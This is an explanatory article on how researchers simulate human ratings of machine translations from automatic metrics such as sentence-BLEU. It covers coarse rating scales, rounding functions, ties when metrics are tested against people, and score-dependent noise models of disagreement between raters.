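# Simulating human ratings from automatic metrics: coarse scales, rater disagreement, and harsh or lenient raters

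## Why researchers simulate human ratings, and what a metric score leaves out

A simulated rater is a program that stands in for a person who grades an AI system's output. Researchers use simulated raters to study learning from human feedback, in which a system improves using the grades people give it. The program usually starts with an automatic metric, a formula that scores an output by comparing it with a known good answer, and then alters that score to resemble a grade a person might give. Much of the early work concerns machine translation, which already had good metrics and large collections of translated text.

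*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) includes a picture of a Facebook page where users can rate a translation from one to five stars. In the picture, the German headline *Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt* is machine-translated as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital". If a professional translator had written "Violent thunderstorm hits the capital", the machine's sentence would score 0.38 out of 1 against that version on sentence-BLEU, a long-established metric for single translations, every time the score was calculated. Readers' star ratings would vary. One reader might give five because the meaning is right, another might give three because "heavy" goes better with rain, and someone who thinks poorly of all machine translation might give one.

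### How sentence-BLEU works

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the BLEU metric, which scores a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with a professional translation, called the reference. Sentence-BLEU applies the calculation to one sentence. For each sequence length from one to four words, it takes the fraction of the machine translation's sequences that also occur in the reference.

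| Length of sequence | Sequences in the machine translation | Found in the reference | Fraction after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 | 3 (thunderstorm, the, capital) | 3/5 |
| 2 words | 4 | 1 (the capital) | 2/5 |
| 3 words | 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 words | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

The four fractions multiply to 0.02, and the fourth root of that is about 0.38. A brevity penalty lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference, because without it a fragment of a few safe words could score very well. Both sentences here have five words, so the penalty does not apply.

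No three-word sequence in the headline matches, so the raw fraction is zero, and one zero would make the whole product zero. This happens often with short sentences. To avoid it, the table uses smoothing, which here means adding one to both counts for sequences of two words or more. Nguyen and colleagues took their add-one smoothing from Chen and Cherry (2014), *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. Other researchers replace a zero count with 0.01, which gives the same headline a score of only about 0.04. Sentence-BLEU scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same smoothing.

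The score also depends heavily on which words the reference translator happened to choose. If the translator had written "over" instead of "hits", the machine's sentence would have scored 0.75, although its quality would have been the same.

### What translation evaluation uses now

Translation researchers have largely replaced BLEU with newer metrics. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly shared tasks, in which many teams compete on the same problem. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic ranking built on MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, which are neural networks that predict a quality score, and on GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a large language model to score translations. CometKiwi uses only the source text and the translation, without a reference. The organisers based the ranking on overlap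 with a reference only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that the newer metrics were reliable for those languages. For these they used chrF++, which counts matching sequences of characters as well as words.

People still decided the official results for the leading systems, and one system that came first on the metrics for nearly every language pair did considerably worse in the human ratings. Most of the raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they mark each error in a passage as minor or major and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. For two language pairs the organisers instead used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters also assign each error to a category and a formula computes the score from the marked errors. In 2026 the conference adopted a contrastive form of ESA, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents as a way to rate several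 translations at once. WMT (2026) announced that it would rank new metrics by how closely their scores correlate with these human scores.

The choice of metric matters less in a simulation than this history might suggest, because the experimenter only needs a number between 0 and 1 to treat as the rating that the output deserves. Any metric can supply this number, called the true score, after rescaling. The score is "true" only by stipulation. Hardly anyone who reads both languages would say that "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" deserves 38 per cent, but a simulation built on sentence-BLEU would use that as its true score.

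### Bandit feedback

Most of the simulations in translation concern a learner that works under a severe restriction. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner receives an input, for example a German sentence.
2. It produces one output, an English translation.
3. It receives a score for that output.

The learner gets only a score for its translation, with no correct translation, no indication of where the mistake lies, and no score for any other translation. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler explain the comparison in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. A gambler who pulls the arm of one machine sees what that machine pays but learns nothing about the others.

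For a twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, Nguyen and colleagues count roughly 10⁹⁴ possible outputs, or arms, of which the learner tries one. So researchers first train a reasonably good translation system on ordinary translated text, then use the scores to improve it. Even then, the learner has to divide its attempts between translations that are already likely to score well and unfamiliar ones that might score better.

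But the restriction is realistic. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017), in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*, compare it to online advertising, where a website records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown but has no data on the ones it did not show. A translation service can similarly ask for a star rating, or assume that users who copy a translation are satisfied and those who correct it are not, but it can rarely expect users to write out a correct translation.

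### Why simulate the rater

The obvious reason to simulate human ratings is that collecting them takes a lot of time. Rating a translation takes far less work than writing one, which is the main attraction of this kind of learning, but the shared task that Sokolov and colleagues describe served about 1.3 million sentences, averaging 6.6 words each. In the 2025 evaluation, ESA raters spent between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds per source word, depending on the language pair. At those speeds, one pass through the shared task's data would take roughly 700 to 3,600 hours. Raters who only gave stars and marked no errors would presumably be faster, but each additional learning algorithm would produce different translations and need its own ratings.

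Experiments also need to be repeated, because an algorithm that samples its translations at random gives a somewhat different result each time, and a single run is weak evidence. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the mean with a confidence interval. With human raters, each repetition would need new ratings, possibly from people who remember the sentences. Simulation also lets the experimenter make a rater harsher without changing anything else about that rater, which no human study can do.

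The third reason matters most for the rest of the subject. When real users' star ratings rise over a month, the translations may have improved, or more generous users may have arrived, and a researcher who has only the ratings cannot easily tell which. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true score of every translation, unaffected by any rater's habits, and can measure the learner against it.

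### The earlier practice: feedback equal to the metric

The first simulations did not use this third advantage, because the learner received the true score itself. Kreutzer and colleagues, for instance, took French texts with existing English translations, hid the English from the learner and used it only to compute scores. Earlier work had computed these scores with smoothed sentence-BLEU. Kreutzer and colleagues instead used a close relative, gGLEU, which has no brevity penalty and takes the lower of two fractions: the share of the machine's word sequences found in the reference, and the share of the reference's sequences found in the machine's output. With this feedback, a system trained on European Parliament proceedings improved by up to 5.89 BLEU points (on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100) when adapted to TED talks.

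The 2017 shared task, which Amazon and Heidelberg University organised for WMT, used the same arrangement in a public competition. Teams had to adapt a German–English system from news to product descriptions. Amazon's server sent out one German sentence, compared the team's translation with a hidden reference and returned its sentence-BLEU score before releasing the next sentence. Teams could submit only one translation of each sentence, so they could not probe the server with variants. The organisers judged the teams chiefly on the same scores. They added up the scores over the whole run (the cumulative reward) and also tracked regret, the average shortfall against an oracle system trained directly on product descriptions and their reference translations.

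Learning was still difficult. The totals work out to an average of 0.17 per sentence for a neural system that did no learning and 0.18 for the same system when it learned from the scores. The best entry, from the University of Maryland, averaged 0.19, and it was essentially a fixed system whose makers had picked training data resembling the product descriptions. The neural oracle averaged 0.60. Several learners finished below the fixed systems they had started from. Cumulative reward partly explains these results, since it counts every failed experiment along the way, but they still show that noise-free scores don't make the problem easy.

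The task did contain noise in its reference translations. Amazon's editors had rewritten many product descriptions freely, and the organisers reversed about half of the data from English–German editing work to make it messier. One German phrase meaning "for strong, shiny nails" had the reference "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine", so a correct literal translation would score badly. About 4 per cent of the German sentences had more than one English version, so the same translation could get two different scores. This noise does not resemble the effect of a five-star scale or of a rater who scores everything harshly.

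### Four gaps between the metric and the person

Nguyen and colleagues objected that all the work on this problem known to them had assumed that the learner receives exactly the score it must optimise. They called the assumption useful for building algorithms and "highly unrealistic", and they listed four things that anyone who collects feedback from users has to take into account:

1. The starting system has the wrong training objective. The measure that its developers trained it on may not correlate perfectly with what people value, such as the ratings of experts.
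2. People give coarse grades. A metric can separate 0.38 from 0.39, whereas a user may have only thumbs up and thumbs down.
3. People disagree. Different raters may respond differently to the same output.
4. Some people are systematically harsh. A rater may consider all of a system's outputs poor. Others lean the opposite way and hand out high scores for mediocre work.

Developers normally train a translation system to make the reference translations probable, word by word. A simulation that then gives feedback as sentence-BLEU reproduces, without any special effort, the mismatch between the objective the system was trained on and the one used to score it.

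Coarse grades, disagreement and harshness all come from the rater. Coarse grades discard information, since two translations of slightly different quality can get the same number of stars. Disagreement adds error that tends to cancel out over many ratings, but harshness does not cancel out, because it pushes all of a rater's grades in the same direction. These problems are not limited to amateurs giving star ratings. The organisers of the 2025 evaluation had every ESA rater complete an identical control task to estimate each rater's bias and reliability. Correlations between raters on this task ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, though each figure is based on three or four people.

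To imitate the three human traits, Nguyen and colleagues placed a perturbation function, a formula that alters the true score, between the metric and the learner. The function may be deterministic, so that a given score always changes in the same way, or it may involve chance, so that the same translation can get different scores if rated more than once. The experimenter keeps the true score and gives the learner only the altered one.

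The metric gives the thunderstorm headline 0.38. A function that imitates a harsh rater might lower this to 0.14, and the learner adjusts itself using only the 0.14, while the experimenter records the original 0.38. If the average recorded score rises over the rounds, the learner is producing better translations, at least by the metric's standard, despite the harsh ratings.

In the 2017 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues applied the functions only while the system learned from ratings, not during its initial training. They treated the unaltered sentence-BLEU score as an expert's rating, the "gold standard" that the system should ultimately satisfy, and harshness and leniency as habits of non-experts. Keeping the unaltered score separate from the simulated rating also makes it possible to compare raters. A learner graded by a harsh rater will get lower marks than one graded by a lenient rater,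 regardless of the quality of their work, but their true scores are on the same scale.

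## Coarse scales: rounding a continuous score to a few grades

Star ratings offer five grades and thumbs offer two. Both are quick to fill in and need no instructions, so a website can put a rating form under every translation. Nguyen and colleagues add that asking people for continuous values can demotivate them "without improving rating quality". The questionnaire design experiment they cite only partly supports this claim.

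### Experiments on the number of grades

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service eleven times in random order, once on each scale from 2 to 11 grades and once by writing down a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the whole questionnaire again, which showed how repeatable each scale's results were (test–retest reliability). Preston and Colman also correlated the ratings on each scale with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant, and asked people to score the scales themselves from 0 (very poor) to 100 (very good).

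| Grades | Test–retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

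In Preston and Colman's study, scales with two, three or four grades gave the least reliable ratings. Reliability peaked at 0.94 with eight or nine grades and was statistically significantly lower with 101. The scales' correlations with the overall rating did not differ significantly, but the overall rating also ran from 0 to 100, which may have inflated the correlation for the 101-grade scale. Preston and Colman recommended 7, 9 or 10 grades and found less justification for the popular five-grade scale.

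People found a number out of 100 slower and harder to give than a grade on a shorter scale, and it was no more reliable. Preston and Colman suggested that people might lose motivation if a scale was too difficult or too simple, but they did not measure this. Judging by the score of 17.8 for the two-grade scale, thumbs up or down could frustrate people more than a long scale does. They advised five or even three grades for people in a hurry, which probably includes most people who rate a translated headline.

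Other studies have reached different conclusions. Preston and Colman's review of earlier work includes one study that found two grades sufficient and another that favoured more than twenty. It also includes a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, in which agreement between raters improved as the number of grades rose to seven, then hardly changed up to 100. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Response*, argue that a form should offer as many grades as are meaningful to the people using it, which may be fewer than they can tell apart when pressed. For example, a rater's choice between 61 and 62 may mean nothing.

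### The case for 0 to 100

Translation researchers have nevertheless moved towards fine scales. The ESA raters described in the previous section score each passage from 0 to 100, and Nguyen and colleagues took their data on disagreement from ratings on a scale of that length. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people judging language agreed more on fine or continuous scales than on coarse ones.

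Good translation systems are now close in quality, so a five-grade scale would give many of their outputs the same grade. A researcher can merge fine grades afterwards but cannot split coarse ones. When many people rate the same translation, the average can also show a small difference that no single rater would report reliably. However, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviewed comparisons of continuous scales with scales of separate grades and found that neither was consistently more reliable or valid.

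Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six large language models, prompted as judges, score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students' average was about equally reliable on all three scales (0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, where 1 is perfect). It agreed best with the models' average on 0 to 5 (0.853), slightly less on 0 to 100 (0.840) and least on 0 to 10 (0.805), though this order varied between tasks. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tested the effect of the numbers printed on the scale and provides little evidence about coarseness.

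Model judges may use only a few grades even when they have many. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), three such judges scored on a scale from 0 to 100, but each gave only 33 to 37 different scores. Weighting each score by how often it occurred reduces this to the equivalent of 9 to 12 grades. One judge, DeepSeek, gave 85, 75, 45 or 65 in 70.2 per cent of cases.

### The rounding function

Nguyen and colleagues imitate a coarse scale by rounding the true score s:

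pert(s; g) = round(g·s) / g

The whole number g is the granularity. The thunderstorm headline has a true score of 0.38. At g = 5, we get 5 × 0.38 = 1.9, which rounds to 2, so the grade is 2/5 = 0.4. At g = 1, the only grades are 0 and 1, like a thumbs down and a thumbs up, and 0.38 becomes 0.

A granularity of g produces g + 1 grades, so g = 5 has six bins:

| True score | Grade | Width of bin |
|---|---|---|
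| 0 to just under 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two end bins are half as wide as the others because true scores cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. A five-star form corresponds to g = 4, with one star as 0 and five stars as 1. On that form, the headline gets 0.5, which is three stars.

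Scores exactly on a boundary go into the higher bin here. Python's built-in `round()` instead rounds halves to the nearest even number, so a score of 0.5 at g = 1 would become 0.

### How large the rounding error is

Neighbouring grades are 1/g apart, so the nearest grade is at most half that distance, 1/(2g), from the true score. This maximum error is 0.1 at g = 5 and 0.5 at g = 1.

The typical error is smaller. If the true scores spread evenly within a full-width bin, the error e is equally likely to take any value from −1/(2g) to 1/(2g). Its mean is zero, and its probability density is g, because the bin is 1/g wide. The variance is the average of e²:

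∫ g·e² de = (2g/3) × (1/(2g))³ = 1/(12g²)

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 1/(g√12), or about 0.058 at g = 5 and 0.289 at g = 1.

This may help explain why reliability stops improving after about seven grades. With seven grades (g = 6), the rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.048. Suppose a rater's own inconsistency has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two errors are unrelated, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is about 0.157. Removing the rounding would only reduce this to 0.15.

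At g = 1 there are only two bins, both half-width, so every score below 0.5 rounds down to 0 and every score above it rounds up to 1. The errors cancel only if scores are spread evenly over the whole range, and real scores aren't. Before learning from ratings, Nguyen and colleagues' German–English system averaged 0.38 and their Chinese–English system 0.33, whereas evenly spread scores would average 0.5.

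Suppose five imaginary translations have true scores of 0.12, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.73, which average 0.38. At g = 5, their grades average 0.40. At g = 1, four get 0 and one gets 1, so the average falls to 0.20. The two-grade scale makes a rater look harsh even when the rater rounds every score to the nearest grade.

Longer scales also have unused grades when scores cluster near zero. Nguyen and colleagues note that most sentence-BLEU scores are much closer to 0 than to 1, which often leaves the upper bins empty. They also tested a Chinese–English system with very little initial training, whose average score was only 0.15. At g = 5, most of its ratings would probably be 0 or 0.2, so the six-grade scale would work almost like a two-grade one.

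### Ties and jumps

Rounding can hide differences between translations or exaggerate them. At g = 5, translations with true scores of 0.31 and 0.49 both get 0.4, so a difference of 0.18 disappears. But translations scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get 0.4 and 0.6, so a difference of 0.02 becomes ten times larger. At g = 1, those last two translations get 0 and 1, the worst and best possible grades.

A jump between grades can be arbitrary. Changing one word in the reference for the thunderstorm headline raises the translation's score from 0.38 to 0.75. With two grades, that would turn a thumbs down into a thumbs up, even though the translation is the same.

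If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that two of them tie after rounding is the sum of the squared bin widths. Rounding produces g − 1 bins of width 1/g and two of width 1/(2g), so the chance is (2g − 1)/(2g²), or 18 per cent at g = 5 and 50 per cent at g = 1. Ties are more common when scores fall mostly in a few bins. Adding noise before rounding makes the boundaries less abrupt, since a translation scoring 0.49 then sometimes gets the higher grade.

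With a model judge, researchers can recover some of the lost detail. The judge assigns a probability to every grade, and the usual procedure keeps only the most probable grade. Suppose the judge gives each of two answers a 60 per cent chance of a 4, with the other 40 per cent on a 3 for the first answer and on a 5 for the second. Both get a 4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 3.6 for the first answer and 4.4 for the second.

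### Ties when researchers test metrics against people

Ties also complicate testing automatic metrics against human ratings, because human ratings often tie and continuous metrics almost never do. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compared different systems' translations of the same sentence in WMT's 2022 data. The human scores tied in 53 per cent of English–German pairs, 44 per cent of English–Russian pairs and 42 per cent of Chinese–English pairs. Two neural metrics, Metric-X and COMET-22, tied in at most 1.3 per cent. The human scores came from MQM, which counts errors, so rounding did not cause these ties. In 40 per cent of the English–German pairs, the raters had found no errors in either translation.

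Researchers often compare a metric's scores with human ratings using Kendall's τ, which counts how often the two put a pair of translations in the same order and how often in opposite orders. Deutsch and colleagues show how this can mislead with an example in which people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric A gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and metric B gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 pairs, A gets one wrong and B gets six wrong, because B separates translations that people consider equal. Yet three versions of τ that WMT had used ignore pairs tied by people, so they give B a perfect 1.0 and A only 0.78.

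Deutsch and colleagues instead count the share of pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly ties. A then scores 0.93 and B 0.60. This accuracy measure is unfair to continuous metrics, which almost never produce exact ties, so the researchers added tie calibration. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold ε, and it chooses the ε that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

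Tie calibration works on pairs of translations, whereas rounding sorts translations into grades. With ε = 0.04, a score of 0.33 ties with both 0.30 and 0.36, but 0.30 and 0.36 do not tie with each other. Deutsch and colleagues also tried sorting Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bins. Its correlation with human ratings rose sharply, but the rise was misleading because τ was undefined when all the scores for a sentence tied, and the calculation dropped those sentences, which removed many of the difficult cases.

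Later researchers have also criticised the new method. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites work by Perrella and colleagues that found tie calibration unreliable. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) object that the accuracy measure penalises tiny and large misorderings equally. On WMT's 2024 English–German data, a dummy metric that gave every translation of a sentence the same score had an accuracy of 0.429, compared with 0.431 for BLEU. They propose correlating the sizes of the differences between translations of the same sentence, which gives the dummy 0 and BLEU 0.151, though one extreme score can distort the result. The older method is still used, for example in *TermJudge* (2026), which tests a metric for specialist terms.

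### Whether raters really round

Simulating ratings by rounding assumes that a rater has an exact score in mind and that the form affects only how that score is converted to a grade. Preston and Colman's data fit this assumption fairly well, since any two of their scales with at least five grades correlated at 0.93 or more. But the same people filled in all the scales in one questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

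The design of a rating scale can also change people's judgements, and rounding cannot reproduce this effect. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others that used two versions of an eleven-grade scale with the same verbal labels at the ends. People chose the lower half less often when the grades were numbered −5 to +5 than when they were numbered 0 to 10, because they took a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality and not just its absence.

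*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses the assumption behind the rounding function in its theoretical analysis, then separately tests whether real language-model judges stay consistent as the number of grades changes. Jo and colleagues found considerable inconsistency when they had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by an average of about 0.10 on a range from 0 to 1, and moved about 20 per cent of texts into a different third of the range.

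Rounding accounts for some of this. A continuous score of 0.30 is in the lowest third of the range, but on a three-grade scale it rounds to 0.5, in the middle. If scores were spread evenly, switching from a continuous to a three-grade scale would move one text in six to a different third. But many of the comparisons didn't involve that switch, and Li and colleagues found inconsistency even though their judges could use fractions. Agreement between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 for detecting toxic text but 0.74 for open-ended questions. The effect on averages can be small. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), moving one judge from a five-grade scale to a 0–100 scale lowered its average by 4.1 points out of 100 on one benchmark and changed it by at most 1.3 on five others.

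### Other ways to divide the scale

Nguyen and colleagues' function uses equal-width bins, except at the two ends. An experimenter could instead use equal-count bins, which put the same number of translations in each grade, or give each simulated rater its own thresholds. The table applies these methods to ten imaginary translations on a five-star form. The translations have an average true score of 0.33, the same as the Chinese–English system had before it learned from ratings. The generous rater adds a star at scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the strict rater at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

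| True score | Equal width (g = 4) | Equal count | Generous rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.22 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.27 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.36 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.44 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.58 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.77 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Tied pairs out of 45** | 12 | 5 | 6 | 13 |

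Equal-width bins are the simplest, and each grade always covers the same range of true scores. But with them, half of these translations get two stars and none gets five. Equal-count bins use every grade and produce the fewest ties, but they make each grade depend on the other translations. The translation scoring 0.58 gets five stars only because the rest are poor. If the experimenter recalculated the bins after every round, the average rating would stay the same however much the system improved, so it is better to set the bins once, using the starting system's translations.

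Personal thresholds are probably the most realistic, since two people can agree about a translation and still disagree about what deserves four stars. These thresholds also build harshness or leniency into the rounding. But a five-star scale needs four thresholds for every rater, and estimating them from real data takes many ratings from each person.

A researcher can also choose unevenly spaced grades for all raters to use. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well model judges grade university-level mathematical proofs, uses 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. It keeps the scale coarse so that human experts and model judges share the same grades. Some models passed many proofs that the experts rejected, and they still did so when the only choices were pass and fail, so the number of grades did not make them lenient.

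## Disagreement between raters: adding noise that depends on the score

The rounding function always turns the same true score into the same grade. People are less consistent, for at least three reasons. They differ from one another, like the three imagined readers who gave the thunderstorm headline five stars, three stars and one. The same person can also change their rating, giving the headline 60 today but perhaps 45 next week. Finally, some outputs are hard to judge. Nearly everyone can agree on a translation that is clearly right or nonsense, but a correct translation in odd English can get a wide range of ratings.

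If ten people each rate a translation once, a researcher cannot separate the differences between people from each person's inconsistency. Separating them requires some people to rate the same translation twice. The organisers of WMT collected such repeats for years, when their raters still ranked translations from best to worst. *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, lists the agreement for four of those years as Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

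| Year | Two different raters | One rater, twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 2012 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2013 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Raters agreed with themselves only somewhat better than they agreed with others. In 2012, κ was 0.33 between two raters and 0.41 when one rater repeated the task, which is 0.67 and 0.59 short of perfect agreement. Comparing these shortfalls is rough because κ values aren't additive, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between raters is inconsistency within each rater.

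### How consistent one rater is

Recent evidence from chatbot ratings supports this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a person who rated the same chatbot reply on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The user had typed "Hello", and the chatbot had returned the greeting and offered to help.

That rating comes from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same person had rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms.

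Both figures probably overstate how inconsistent raters are. Only 19.9 per cent of all PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so the people who supplied many pairs must have been much more consistent than the median rater. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, one prompt should have been more harmful than the other, so a consistent rater would have scored them differently. On the other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

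Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to use demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural information to predict which PluriHarms raters would be inconsistent. These variables explained little or none of the variation. Some people may still be reliably less consistent than others, but a researcher could not use this information to identify them in advance. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies either, since they persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

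The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common average. The scale could explain part of this result, because a rater who puts most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The effect of hard items is more difficult to establish. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. From their own reading of each case, they attributed 25 to content nobody would have a real opinion about, such as the greeting, and 14 to content a person could reasonably judge in two ways. For example, one person gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one day and evasive the other.

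*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) found less evidence of difficult passages. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return", then repeated the work twice, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. The boundaries stayed fairly stable (κ of 0.47 to 0.73) but the labels did not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had designed the labels. If a few difficult passages had caused the changes, all three attempts would have disagreed there. Passages where all three disagreed were slightly rarer than if the same number of changes had been scattered at random. The study had only one reader, and labeling episodes is a different task from grading, so the result is weak evidence about how much a passage's difficulty matters for translations.

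### The ratings behind the 2017 noise model

To make their simulated disagreement realistic, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 machine translations, each rated by several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They cite a study by Graham and colleagues that explains the rating method. The worker sees a reference translation in grey and a machine translation in black, and moves a slider to show how adequately the black text expresses the meaning of the grey. The slider has 100 positions but no numbers. Workers don't see the original sentence, so they only need to know English.

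Many workers on such sites click at random to earn money quickly. Graham and colleagues therefore put three kinds of checks into every batch of 100 translations: exact repeats, reference translations presented as machine output, and copies with some words removed, such as four from a translation of 9 to 15 words. They kept a worker's ratings only if removing words lowered the scores by clearly more than the worker's scores varied between exact repeats. In the Spanish–English part of the study, 94 of 319 workers passed this test for adequacy.

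If the 7,200 translations went through the same filter, the noise model describes unusually careful non-experts. Users who click on stars under a translation are not screened this way, and their ratings may vary more.

Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many ratings each translation received or whether they standardised the ratings first. Standardising means subtracting each worker's average from their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation, which removes differences in severity. The crowd-rating study doesn't settle either point. It was designed to compare whole translation systems, so it spread its ratings over many sentences. For scores of single sentences, it refers readers to an earlier experiment in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015), which collected between 14 and 40 ratings of each translation and found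 about 15 sufficient. WMT (2016) standardised each worker's ratings and then averaged the ratings of each translation.

The 2017 formula runs from 0 to 100, which suggests that the ratings were unstandardised, since standardised ratings centre on 0 and mostly lie between −2 and 2. If so, part of the scatter that Nguyen and colleagues measured comes from consistently harsh and lenient workers.

An uncorrected standard deviation is too small because each rating is compared with an average that includes it. With k ratings per translation, it is about √((k − 1)/k) times the true value, which makes it about 3 per cent too low with 15 ratings and 29 per cent too low with two.

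### The formula

Nguyen and colleagues treated the average rating of each translation as its true score and plotted the standard deviation of the individual ratings against it. The scatter was small at both ends of the scale and large in the middle, so they fitted one rising and one falling straight line. A simulated rating is then a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the true score s:

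pert(s; λ) = Normal(s, λσ(s)²)

σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50

σ(s) = 67 − 0.67s if s is 50 or more

Here σ(s) is the standard deviation for a translation with score s, and λ, the rater variance, multiplies the variance σ(s)². At λ = 1, the simulated ratings have the spread given by the fitted lines.

The thunderstorm headline has a true score of 38 on this scale, so σ = 0.64 × 38 − 0.02, or about 24.3. Roughly two thirds of its simulated ratings will fall between 14 and 62. The two lines don't meet at s = 50. The rising line reaches 32.0 and the falling line starts at 33.5, which is the value the formula uses.

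| True score | σ(s) | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 40.0 |
| 38 | 24.3 | 48.5 |
| 50 | 33.5 | 50.0 |
| 75 | 16.8 | 43.3 |
| 95 | 3.4 | 21.8 |

Scatter must shrink near the ends of the scale because ratings cannot go past them. For a translation to average 95, nearly everyone must rate it close to 100. A single rating of 40 would need eleven ratings of 100 to balance it. The scatter for a given average m is greatest when everyone chooses either 0 or 100. A fraction m/100 of the raters then choose 100, and the standard deviation is √(m(100 − m)), which is shown in the last column of the table. The fitted values stay below this limit, and far below it near the ends, so the crowd workers agreed about very good and very bad translations more closely than a bounded scale requires.

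The fitted scatter is suspiciously large in the middle of the scale. The formula assigns a standard deviation of 33.5 to a translation with an average rating of 50, while numbers picked uniformly at random from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of only 28.9. Real ratings can reach 33.5 if they cluster towards both ends, with some people approving of a translation and others rejecting it. But a bell curve puts most ratings near the middle and some below 0 or above 100.

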